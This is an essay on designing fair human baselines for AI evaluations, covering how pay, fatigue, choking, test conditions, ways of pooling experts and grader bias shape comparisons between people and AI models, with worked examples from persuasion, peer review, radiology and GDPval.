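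The Shanghai pupils were presumably already trying hard, though their higher scores also left them less room to improve. Either way, the unpaid test came close to measuring ability in Shanghai, while the American scores also reflected effort. An evaluator can't fix this by applying a standard correction for low motivation to every human baseline, because the two groups would have needed different corrections. The gain late in the test also suggests that some of what looks like poor stamina in an unpaid group is a decision to stop trying. But the prizes offered to Indian pupils did not slow the decline in their performance.

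### Pay and IQ scores

Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2011) estimated a much larger effect of pay in a meta-analysis of intelligence tests. Across 46 samples with 2,008 people, rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. The gain was about 14 points in samples that started with below-average scores and 4 points in those that started above average.

Some of the largest effects came from experiments by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to making false statements in connection with his research on drugs. His plea doesn't prove that his data on IQ and rewards were false, but a meta-analysis can't support a precise figure when it has large outliers from an unreliable source and many of the remaining samples are small.

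Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022) ran three new randomised experiments with 1,201 adults. Pay had no statistically significant effect in any of them, and the combined estimate was about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. Choosing between this estimate and the other one, 0.64, would matter a good deal for a baseline that ranks an AI system by the share of people it outperforms. A gain of 0.64 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 74th, while a gain of 0.17 moves them only to about the 57th.

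Part of the disagreement could reflect a real difference between the groups tested, because many of the earlier samples were schoolchildren, who may care less about a psychologist's test than adults who volunteered for one. The smaller figure is the better guide for adult volunteers.

### Very large rewards and choking

Large rewards can also worsen performance. Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2009) had 87 people in rural India play six games that tested memory, creativity or motor skill. Depending on their group, players could earn up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, and 400 rupees was most of a month's spending for a typical local person. The groups with small and medium rewards won a little over a third of the money available to them, while the group with the largest rewards won about a fifth.

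A second experiment, with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps to explain when this happens. The students did two tasks, each once for up to $30 and once for up to $300. When they only had to press two keys alternately as fast as possible, the larger reward raised their performance from 40% to 78% of the maximum. When they had to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10, their performance fell from 63% to 43%. Key-pressing takes little except effort, so the improvement there fits Camerer and Hogarth's distinction, but a lack of know-how alone would not predict that the students would get worse at the arithmetic.

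High stakes can make people perform worse than their skill allows, which psychologists call choking under pressure. Camerer and Hogarth note that professional basketball players make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. Stronger opponents probably don't explain the drop, because nobody defends against a free throw, but fatigue might, because the playoffs come at the end of a long season.

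There are two main accounts of choking. In the distraction account, worry takes up working memory, the limited capacity for holding and using information in the mind, leaving less for the task. In the self-monitoring account, anxious people start to control each step of a skill that normally runs by itself, which disrupts it. The first predicts trouble with unfamiliar reasoning problems, and the second with well-practised movements.

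Sian Beilock and colleagues found evidence for both. In mental arithmetic, pressure hurt performance on demanding problems that people hadn't practised, but not on problems whose answers they had learned by heart, which is consistent with worry using up working memory. In golf putting, people who had trained in front of a camera did not choke later, presumably because they had grown used to thinking about themselves while putting. Training with a distracting second task did not prevent choking. Marci DeCaro and colleagues (2011) found that a reward for doing well harmed performance on a task that relied on working memory, while being on camera harmed performance on a task that people do better without deliberate thought.

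Most AI evaluations test reasoning, so distraction is the bigger concern. Contractors who are offered a bonus for speed and have their screens recorded, as METR's were, are under both kinds of pressure. However, the choking experiments used short tasks, and someone with a whole day can recover from a nervous start. The Nairobi students had more at stake, relative to their income, than most of Ariely's players, yet did no worse than those offered small bonuses. They could respond to the pressure by taking longer, which may have protected them. The risk of choking is a reason to avoid combining a very large prize with a tight time limit, but it is only weak evidence that well-paid experts underperform.

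### Expert persuaders at their best

Pay alone does little for people who lack the right skills, so an evaluation meant to measure people at their best has to recruit skilled participants and give them time to prepare. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went further in this direction than almost any other comparison. In their main experiments, members of the public chatted by text with a human or an AI model that argued for one of ten positions on British policy. These members of the public rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

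| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Paid preparation | Live practice | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | None | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | None | 3 hours | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | None | None | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
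| The debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours | 7 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions and chose the policy positions themselves. Every group except the first competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. If all 56 debaters had an equal chance, these prizes were worth about £45 to each of them. A second bonus, worth more on average, paid the tournament performers and the debaters for every conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. The debaters earned about £159 each from it in the first study. This bonus gave people with no hope of a top-four place a reason to keep trying in each conversation, unlike the poker volunteers who fell behind against DeepStack.

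The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions, for which 43 debaters returned to use a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The AI still led after coaching, though by less than its earlier 6.0 points. The table's last row shows the lead after coaching, which comes from that study alone.

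The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, its lead was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, those that made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

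The slowed-down AI is the fairer opponent if the aim is to judge who makes the better case in a message of a given length, so the tie is the relevant result for that question. But speed is part of the AI's ability and should count if the aim is to predict who would win over more people in an online chat.

The experiments suggest that low pay, short notice and unfamiliarity with the format probably do not explain the AI's lead. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 4.0 points below the AI's average. If low effort had been the main problem, at least a few highly motivated experts would probably have come close. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because people often held several conversations in a row without becoming less effective.

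The study doesn't show how much difference the money made, because the groups differed in talent, preparation and pay at once, and no group of debaters worked without a bonus. The chat rules also slowed people down by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the conversations but may have widened the gap. The results don't cover speech, where people can convey more than they can by typing, or persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

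The canvassers' second task was closer to their usual work, though they still had to do it by text. They were paid £140 an hour to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which their firm had raised more than £800,000. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control conversation, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

### Well-paid reviewers

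King and Worthington made a similar attempt with academic peer review in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). Journal reviewers are normally unpaid and often rushed. King and Worthington instead used 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to read a whole draft and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Reviewers who do a good job can expect more paid work. In a survey, 88% of the 74 authors who responded rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

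Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, in one version with the same instructions as the human reviewers. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review won every overall comparison (Turner 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). Three former journal editors, who didn't know that one of the reviews came from an AI, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

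The AI judge is the weakest part of the design, because models may be biased towards text that resembles their own. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still came out ahead. The editors' choices are a more independent check, but the sample is small. Treating their 30 judgments as independent gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 96% in favour of the AI, but the judgments came from only three editors, so the real uncertainty is larger.

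Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they couldn't judge a review's scientific depth. Other studies used authors as judges, with mixed results. In a study Li describes, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In a much larger study at an AI conference, they preferred AI reviews in more categories but complained of nitpicking and weak judgement of the big picture. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that an AI model had generated the criteria for the comparison, that almost all the papers were quantitative, and that the editors may have been outside their own fields. The last two points would limit how widely the result applies, even if the judging was sound.

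King and Worthington's result can't be explained by saying that the reviewers were unpaid and careless, but it is less clear that they were people "at their best", as the paper's title describes them. The reviewers were doing a paid job for an author, often before ChatGPT existed, and had no reason to find every fault. Nobody offered them a bonus for each valid criticism or an extra day to look for more. The baseline is probably closer to good, conscientious work than to the most an expert could do, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters were competing directly against the AI's score. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers, which is the purpose of the reviews.

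### How studies set and report pay

Studies of people making decisions with an AI's help depend heavily on crowdworkers, and many describe their pay too briefly for a reader to judge its influence. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies published up to November 2023. Forty-seven combined a base payment with a bonus, roughly 40 mentioned only a base payment, like the flat sums in Hartmann's pronoun study, and nine did not describe the components of their payment scheme. Researchers usually did not explain why they chose the amount. A few referred to the minimum wage or the platform's recommendations, which concern fairness to workers and give little indication of how much effort the task needs.

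The rule for earning a bonus can matter even when the total stays the same. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort. Someone who cares only about the payoff will accept the AI's answer when

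P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and a participant would give up a penny to avoid the work, that penny is a sixth of the reward. The participant then does better by accepting the AI's answer even when it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. A participant who is neither careless nor confused can therefore follow bad advice, because the expected gain from checking it is less than a penny. Higher stakes shrink this gap but never remove it.

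To test the idea, Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify 30 distorted images with an AI's help. All three payment schemes had the same maximum, £1.80:

| Scheme | Reward for any correct answer | Bonus for solving it correctly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI had low confidence |

The targeted bonus made people less likely to follow wrong advice and improved the joint results of people and AI. The fixed bonus led some participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of the right answer. For example, it rewarded them for working alone even on images where the AI was much more reliable. Evaluators who let participants use AI tools could likewise get quite different human baselines from equally skilled people on the same budget, depending on what the bonus rewards.

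## Expert panels and medical reader studies

Besides setting pay, an evaluator has to decide which cases each expert sees, in what order, and how to combine several experts' answers into one score. Medical researchers have worked on these decisions for decades, partly because regulators ask for evidence before a company can sell software that reads scans.

### A multi-reader, multi-case study, step by step

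The usual test of such software is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which a group of doctors reads a set of cases under two or more conditions, most often with and without the software's help. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends this design for programs that mark suspicious areas on an image. A study based on the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is non-binding guidance, could run like this:

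1. The researchers establish a reference standard, meaning the best available answer for each case. It can come from a biopsy, a later examination or the judgement of clinicians who don't take part as readers.
2. They recruit readers who resemble the software's future users and train them on cases from outside the test.
3. Every reader reads every case, so nobody's score depends on getting an easy set.
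4. In the first session, readers judge a random half of the cases alone and the other half with the software.
5. After a washout period of at least four weeks, which gives readers time to forget the images, they read all the cases again with the two conditions swapped.
6. The researchers calculate the uncertainty from the differences between readers as well as between cases.

Steps 4 and 5 counterbalance the order. Suppose the software adds 3 percentage points to readers' accuracy, but readers are bored by the second session and do 4 points worse in it:

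| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the cases | 75% alone | 74% with software |
| Second half of the cases | 78% with software | 71% alone |

Readers average 76% with the software and 73% alone, so the comparison shows the software's true benefit of 3 percentage points. If every reader had worked alone first, the software would have appeared to lower accuracy by 1 percentage point.

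The boredom cancels out because it affects both conditions equally, but it doesn't cancel when people are compared with a machine working alone. Randomising the order of cases spreads fatigue evenly across them, so no case looks harder just because it came late, but the human average still includes the fatigue.

Step 6 matters because 500 readings by five doctors are much weaker evidence than 500 readings by 500 doctors. If R readers each read C cases, the variance of their average score is

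σ²_R / R + σ²_C / C + σ²_E / (R × C)

The three terms come from differences in skill between readers, differences in difficulty between cases, and everything else. Suppose five readers average 80% on 100 cases, with standard deviations of 6 points between readers and 30 points between cases. The terms are then 7.2, 9 and 1.3, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points. Treating the 500 readings as independent would give 1.8. With five readers, the standard error can't fall below 2.7 points however many cases they read. AI evaluations with a handful of experts and hundreds of questions have the same problem.

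### Clinic and laboratory

The FDA warns that readers in a study may behave differently when they know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. David Gur and colleagues (2008) tested this with nine experienced radiologists, who read a set of mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had earlier judged in the clinic. The radiologists performed better on average in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. A laboratory baseline can therefore understate experts' usual performance and exaggerate the differences between them.

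Where radiologists read the cases seems to matter less than whether the patients are real. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant overall difference. The radiologists knew it was a test in both places. They weren't randomly assigned to a place, though, so differences between the two groups could have hidden an effect.

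Test sets also contain far more disease than ordinary work. About 0.3% of women at screening have breast cancer, so a realistic set with 50 cancers would need almost 17,000 women. A reader who spent a minute on each would need about 280 hours. Researchers therefore add cancer cases to the set, which can change how readers behave.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, managed to test the same cases both ways. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Each case went to one radiologist. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory. The last two rows apply the signal detection formulas to the error rates:

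| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. Readers in the clinic were stricter about what they flagged, as one would expect when cancer is rare. But if they had kept their laboratory sensitivity and only become strict enough to flag 20% of healthy women, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers. The remaining difference suggests that they also searched less thoroughly, or it could be chance, since the study had only 100 cases and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. (The 30% is not a normal miss rate, because some of the cancers came from earlier mammograms that doctors had read as clear.)

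These results are hard to attribute to fatigue, because readers missed fewer cancers in the laboratory, where the session lasted about three hours. Evans and colleagues also consider low motivation an unlikely cause, because readers in the clinic believed they were judging real patients. Someone who knows that cancer is rare will be strict from the first case, before getting tired. But the English screening readers also became stricter during long sessions, so a strict criterion alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

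Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic, while Evans's missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. Part of the difference arises because Gur and colleagues' measure of performance counted false alarms as well as missed cancers, but the d′ values above are still higher in the laboratory. Together, the studies show that test conditions change experts' results, but they don't support a single correction from laboratory to clinic. The rarity effect at least has a predictable direction in AI comparisons. A test set in which half the cases are cancers will make doctors look better at finding cancer than they are in practice, while a program with a fixed threshold won't adjust to how common cancer is.

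### Combining several experts

When several experts answer the same question, the human score depends on how the evaluator combines them. Suppose three equally good experts each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 70% | Leaves out what experts gain by working together |
| Best individual | 70% | Luck inflates the score if the evaluator picks the best afterwards |
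| Majority vote | 78.4% | Fails when most experts make the same mistake |
| Discussion to consensus | Depends on the group | Senior or confident members can sway the others |
| Delphi method | Depends on the group | Takes time, and people drop out between rounds |
| Solved by anyone | 97.3% | Somebody has to recognise the right answer |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. The rounds can also be days apart, so the experts needn't all be tired at once, while a group at the end of a long meeting may agree just to finish.

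The majority is right when all three experts are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The gain of 8.4 points depends on the experts making different mistakes. Here is what happens if their errors have something in common, while each expert still averages 70%:

| What the experts share | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% |
| Tiredness: all score 80% in the morning and 60% in the afternoon | 77.2% |
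| Difficulty: all score 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half | 70.9% |
| Everything: they always give the same answer | 70.0% |

Even with a severe afternoon slump, shared tiredness removes only about a seventh of the gain from a majority vote, while questions that are hard for everyone remove most of it. But voting can make the slump look worse. The individual experts drop by 20 points in the afternoon, while the panel drops by almost 25, from 89.6% to 64.8%. An evaluator can't rely on a panel to remove the effect of fatigue if all its members have worked the same long day.

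A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best expert. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2016) found that pooling doctors' readings of mammograms and skin images beat the best doctor in a group when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when they differed a lot.

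### Pooled diagnoses

Michael Barnett and colleagues (2019) studied pooled diagnoses using 1,572 cases from an online platform, where 2,069 doctors and medical students had listed possible diagnoses. They counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals' lists were correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the combined lists of nine people.

That is better than the 78% the voting formula predicts for a majority of nine independent people who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 62.5% of the time. Diagnosis has many possible wrong answers, so doctors who are wrong tend to disagree with one another, while those who are right agree. Combining whole lists also keeps the second and third choices, which a simple vote discards. However, the nine people never met, and discussion might have led a real group to abandon a correct answer.

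Screening programmes try to keep readers' opinions separate for the same reason. In the Dutch study *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), two radiographers and then two radiologists read 106,093 mammograms. The radiologists at first did not know what the radiographers had recommended. Knowing might have led them to repeat the radiographers' mistakes.

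### "Solved by anyone" and repeated attempts

If k people each have an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The same formula applies to k attempts by an AI system, so a fair comparison should give both sides the same number of attempts. Comparing one person with the best of 50 attempts by a machine mostly measures the effect of the extra attempts.

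The assumption that attempts are independent is weak. In the FrontierMath competition, the average team solved 19% of the problems. If each of the eight teams had independently had a 19% chance of solving each problem, together they would have solved about 81%. They actually solved 35%, because they mostly succeeded and failed on the same problems. Repeated attempts by one AI model may overlap even more, since they share the same training and gaps in knowledge. Eight people with different backgrounds could therefore gain more from combining their results than eight runs of a model with the same average score.

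Eight people can each start fresh on a task, as a model can on each attempt, but one person trying eight times would get tired and remember earlier failures.

The rule makes most sense where a correct answer is easy to confirm, as when a program can be run against its tests. A patient gains little if one of eight doctors names the right disease but nobody can tell which one.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

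The choice between an individual and a team is central to a well-known medical comparison, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. One AI model answers the questions from the case file, and another judges the diagnosis.

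| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Average of 21 physicians | 19.9% |
| Best physician | 41% |
| OpenAI's o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% |
| Microsoft's system, several simulated panels using o3 | 85.5% |

(The physicians worked on the 56 most recent cases and the AI figures cover all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on the 56.)

The physicians were all generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not consult colleagues or use search engines, other online sources or AI models. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the published answers are online, and they acknowledge that ordinary practice is different. They also ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital-like team. The study compared individual generalists with software that simulates a team of doctors. But the simulated team accounts for only about 7 points of the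 lead, since o3 without it was already 59 points ahead of the average physician.

Fatigue can explain even less. Each physician completed about 36 cases at 11.8 minutes per case, or roughly seven hours of work. If tiredness had halved their accuracy in the second half of the cases, their accuracy when fresh would have been about 27%. Sessions had no time limit, but the physicians were told to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

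References would probably have helped more, though not enough. In a Google study of the same kind of case, Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to list up to ten possible diagnoses. The list included the right one about 35% of the time when doctors worked unaided and 44% when they could search. A similar gain would bring Microsoft's physicians to about 30%. The lack of specialists is harder to adjust for, because nobody measured how often a generalist and the right specialist together would have solved these cases. A generalist who suspects an unusual cancer, for example, would normally refer the patient to an oncologist.

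The best physician's score of 41% probably reflects some luck as well as real skill. If all 21 physicians had the same true accuracy of 20%, luck alone would make the best score about 32% over 36 cases.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a critique of claims that AI has passed expert baselines, notes that the evaluators were affiliated with the company whose system they tested. Thomas Buckley and colleagues at Harvard (2025) provide some outside support for the strength of o3. They gave it 377 cases from the same journal series, and it ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of them. They presented the information differently from the company's test, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Current models are several generations newer than o3, which makes it even less likely that rested generalists with a search engine would catch up. We don't yet know whether a full hospital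 team would. Performance on everyday patients is also unknown, because every case in the test was difficult and no patient was healthy.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with experts on work products instead of answers. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled human and AI products and said which was better.

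Using work from people's real jobs avoids some problems of a test session. The tasks went through an average of five reviews, with revisions in between. If the revisions improved the experts' finished work as well as the requests, the human baseline is closer to experts at their best than to experts on an ordinary day. The completion times, which average 404 minutes across the 220 tasks, are less reliable because the experts reported them themselves, though other professionals checked them for plausibility.

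The AI systems' results have changed quickly:

| When | Leading system reported | Wins or ties against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| Later conference poster | Not named | about 74% |
| April 2026 | GPT‑5.5 | 84.9% |

The middle figure comes from the team's updated poster on *GDPval*, and the last from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI runs the benchmark and sells some of the systems tested on it, a conflict of interest that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also raises.

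A system can win on GDPval without being able to do the job, because the instructions are complete and the system delivers its work once, with no conversation. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI still uses the benchmark to study demand. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the company's strongest models faster. The correlation was 0.34 across only 19 departments, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

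Each task also has only one expert's work as the human standard. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compared finance professionals' valuation models with one another and found that a third of the pairs scored below 0.70 on agreement, even with every tolerance at four times its normal width. A system could therefore lose to one analyst and beat another equally good one.

### Tired and hurried graders

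Comparing two work products in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average. For each AI system, three graders judged each of three attempts at 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons, or about a working year for one person. Tired or careless graders could make the result wrong even if the original experts were rested and careful.

Careless mistakes pull the result towards a draw. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the AI system's work is really better, and q the chance that a grader picks the better product. Leaving ties aside, the system's measured win rate is

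½ + (2q − 1)(w − ½)

| True win rate | Careful graders, q = 0.9 | Tired graders, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% |

Tired graders help whichever side is behind. In 2025 that was mostly the AI systems, and by 2026 it was the human experts. Averaging more graders' verdicts makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Using the majority verdict of three graders for each comparison reduces it, if the three aren't all tired.

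GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If they made independent mistakes and every comparison had a better side, each grader would pick that side about 82% of the time. Those assumptions can't be quite right, because they would cap any system's score at 82%, and GPT‑5.5 scored 84.9%. Graders probably agree more when one side is clearly better, and some disagreements are differences in taste.

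Counting ties together with wins can bias the result in the AI system's favor when graders hurry. Suppose careful graders would give the system 35% wins, 15% ties and 50% losses, so that it wins or ties half the time. If hurried graders call a fifth of those wins and a fifth of those losses ties, the figures become 28%, 32% and 40%. The system now wins or ties 60% of the time without having improved. Reporting wins and ties separately would reveal the change.

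A grader in a hurry may also rely on appearance, since checking a spreadsheet's formulas takes much longer than noticing its layout. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 45 to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Graders swayed by presentation could explain the gap, but so could a model that is good at slides, or the different occupations represented in each format. The blinding was also imperfect, because some systems had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name, so graders with a prejudice for or against AI could sometimes act on it.

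Graders' standards can shift during a batch. Helen Wang, Jiaxin Pei and Jun Li (2024) studied some 30 million grades from an American university, where the grading software listed students alphabetically by default. Students late in the alphabet received about 0.6 points out of 100 less than those at the beginning, and the pattern reversed when graders worked from Z to A. Fatigue is a plausible cause. The effect is small, and it cancels if graders judge human and AI work side by side, but not if they score all the human work first.

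Showing graders a suggested answer can also inflate their agreement. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, two software engineers grading the same work agreed on 85% of individual criteria. But where the AI graders were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it. Tired engineers have an incentive to confirm the verdict, and when both do, they agree with each other and with the AI. The 85% is therefore probably higher than it would have been if the engineers had graded independently.

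Evaluators increasingly leave the grading entirely to AI. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. For a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis, *WorkGenesis* (2026) had two AI models score each product against a list of criteria and averaged the results. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used one model to compare AI products with the experts', and each kind came first equally often. This precaution also protects against human graders who skim the second product. In that study, three candidate AI judges agreed with each other in 72 to 77% of comparisons. AI graders don't get tired, but they can share a preference for a certain style, and repeating the grading won't average that out. GDPval scores from AI graders and from human experts are therefore different measurements, even when the tasks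 and the human work are the same.

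## Designs for a fairer human baseline

Evaluators can choose how long people work, the order of the tasks, the pay and the rules for giving up, but not how much stamina people have. The steps below are a procedure based on the evidence about what evaluators can choose. Parts of it are routine in medicine, psychology or economics, and others are proposals that still need testing.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Standing |
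|---|---|---|
| State the target quantity | Names the people, their condition and the time they get | Routine for the people, a proposal for their condition |
| Recruit for it | Matches skill, experience and familiarity with the work | Routine, but budgets often prevent it |
| Cap sessions | Sets a maximum length and schedules breaks | Common in laboratories, occasional in AI evaluations |
| Randomise task order | Draws a separate order for each person | Routine |
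| Vary the stakes | Assigns two or more levels of reward at random | Routine in economics, a proposal for AI baselines |
| Pay for persistence | Makes continuing worth at least as much as leaving | A proposal |
| Record people's state | Logs sleep, time on task, effort and reasons for stopping | Routine for effort and dropouts, a proposal for sleep |
| Publish the conditions | Reports all of the above with the score | Partly covered by reporting standards |

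RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) sorts good practice for evaluating general-purpose AI into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Most of the steps above are design decisions, so they can't be added once the results are in.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains the most detailed rules, with 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare them with the rest. It deliberately excludes evaluations that only run models on benchmarks, so applying it to human baselines is an extension. The extension is fairly safe because participants without AI in such a trial also do set tasks under conditions a researcher chose. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

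### The target and the people

A human baseline for an accounting benchmark could aim to estimate the share of tasks that a licensed accountant with five years' experience gets right within two hours when rested and offered a bonus for accuracy, or the share the same accountant gets right at a random hour of an ordinary working week. The fact that real workers get tired is an objection to testing rested people only if the claim is about ordinary work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining the target population separately from the people who take part, and reporting how well the two match. Including rest and stakes in that definition would add a sentence or two to a study plan.

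Recruiting the right people is harder, because experts are expensive. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance. One had recruited law students instead of practising lawyers because the budget wouldn't cover lawyers' time. Testing many students gives a more precise result than testing a few lawyers, but it doesn't answer the original question about lawyers. One compromise is to test the instructions and pay scheme on students, and keep the few lawyers the budget can afford for the score itself. Evaluators shouldn't assume that lawyers tire as fast as the students did, since radiology residents lost accuracy over a day in which qualified radiologists did not.

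*BRIDGE* (2026) describes how to use AI models' performance on a task to predict how long it would take people, without running new human studies. The method needs real human times to calibrate its scale. If those times came from people who rushed or quit, the predictions will contain the same error.

### Sessions and pay

In the human baseline planned for *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of how AI agents behave in games where players' interests partly conflict, 50 people each do 24 tasks. This takes each person 10 to 12 hours, spread over several days in sessions of at most two hours. The two-hour cap is more a convention than a finding. Students kept up their average scores on a five-and-a-half-hour test, but attention in monitoring tasks can slip within half an hour, so the cap should be shorter for work of that kind. Tasks that need more than a day have to run over several sessions, and people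 may go on thinking about them overnight, so evaluators should report both the hours at the keyboard and the days between start and finish.

Pay schemes shouldn't reward people for leaving a hard task, as METR's did. The human tests for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) created a weaker form of this incentive. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. They got through about nine environments on average, so solving all nine would have earned an extra $45, and someone stuck on one could earn more by moving on. A small group did cycle rapidly through the environments with little effort, but the fixed fee could also explain this, because it paid people for completing the session however hard they tried.

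One remedy is to pay for the whole slot instead of each hour worked. Here is how that could work for an eight-hour slot at $100 an hour:

| What the contractor does | Pay |
|---|---|
| Solves the task after three hours | $800 |
| Works for eight hours without solving it | $800 |
| Gives up after three hours, or submits a wrong answer then | $300 |

Under this scheme, people who solve the task early get the remaining time free, so they have a reason to work quickly but no reason to give up. It costs more than hourly pay. It also tempts people to wait out the time without working, so it needs a bonus for correct answers and a log of activity. A pilot would show whether the scheme works and how long the tasks take. Kaur and colleagues found that only a few studies reported task duration alongside pay.

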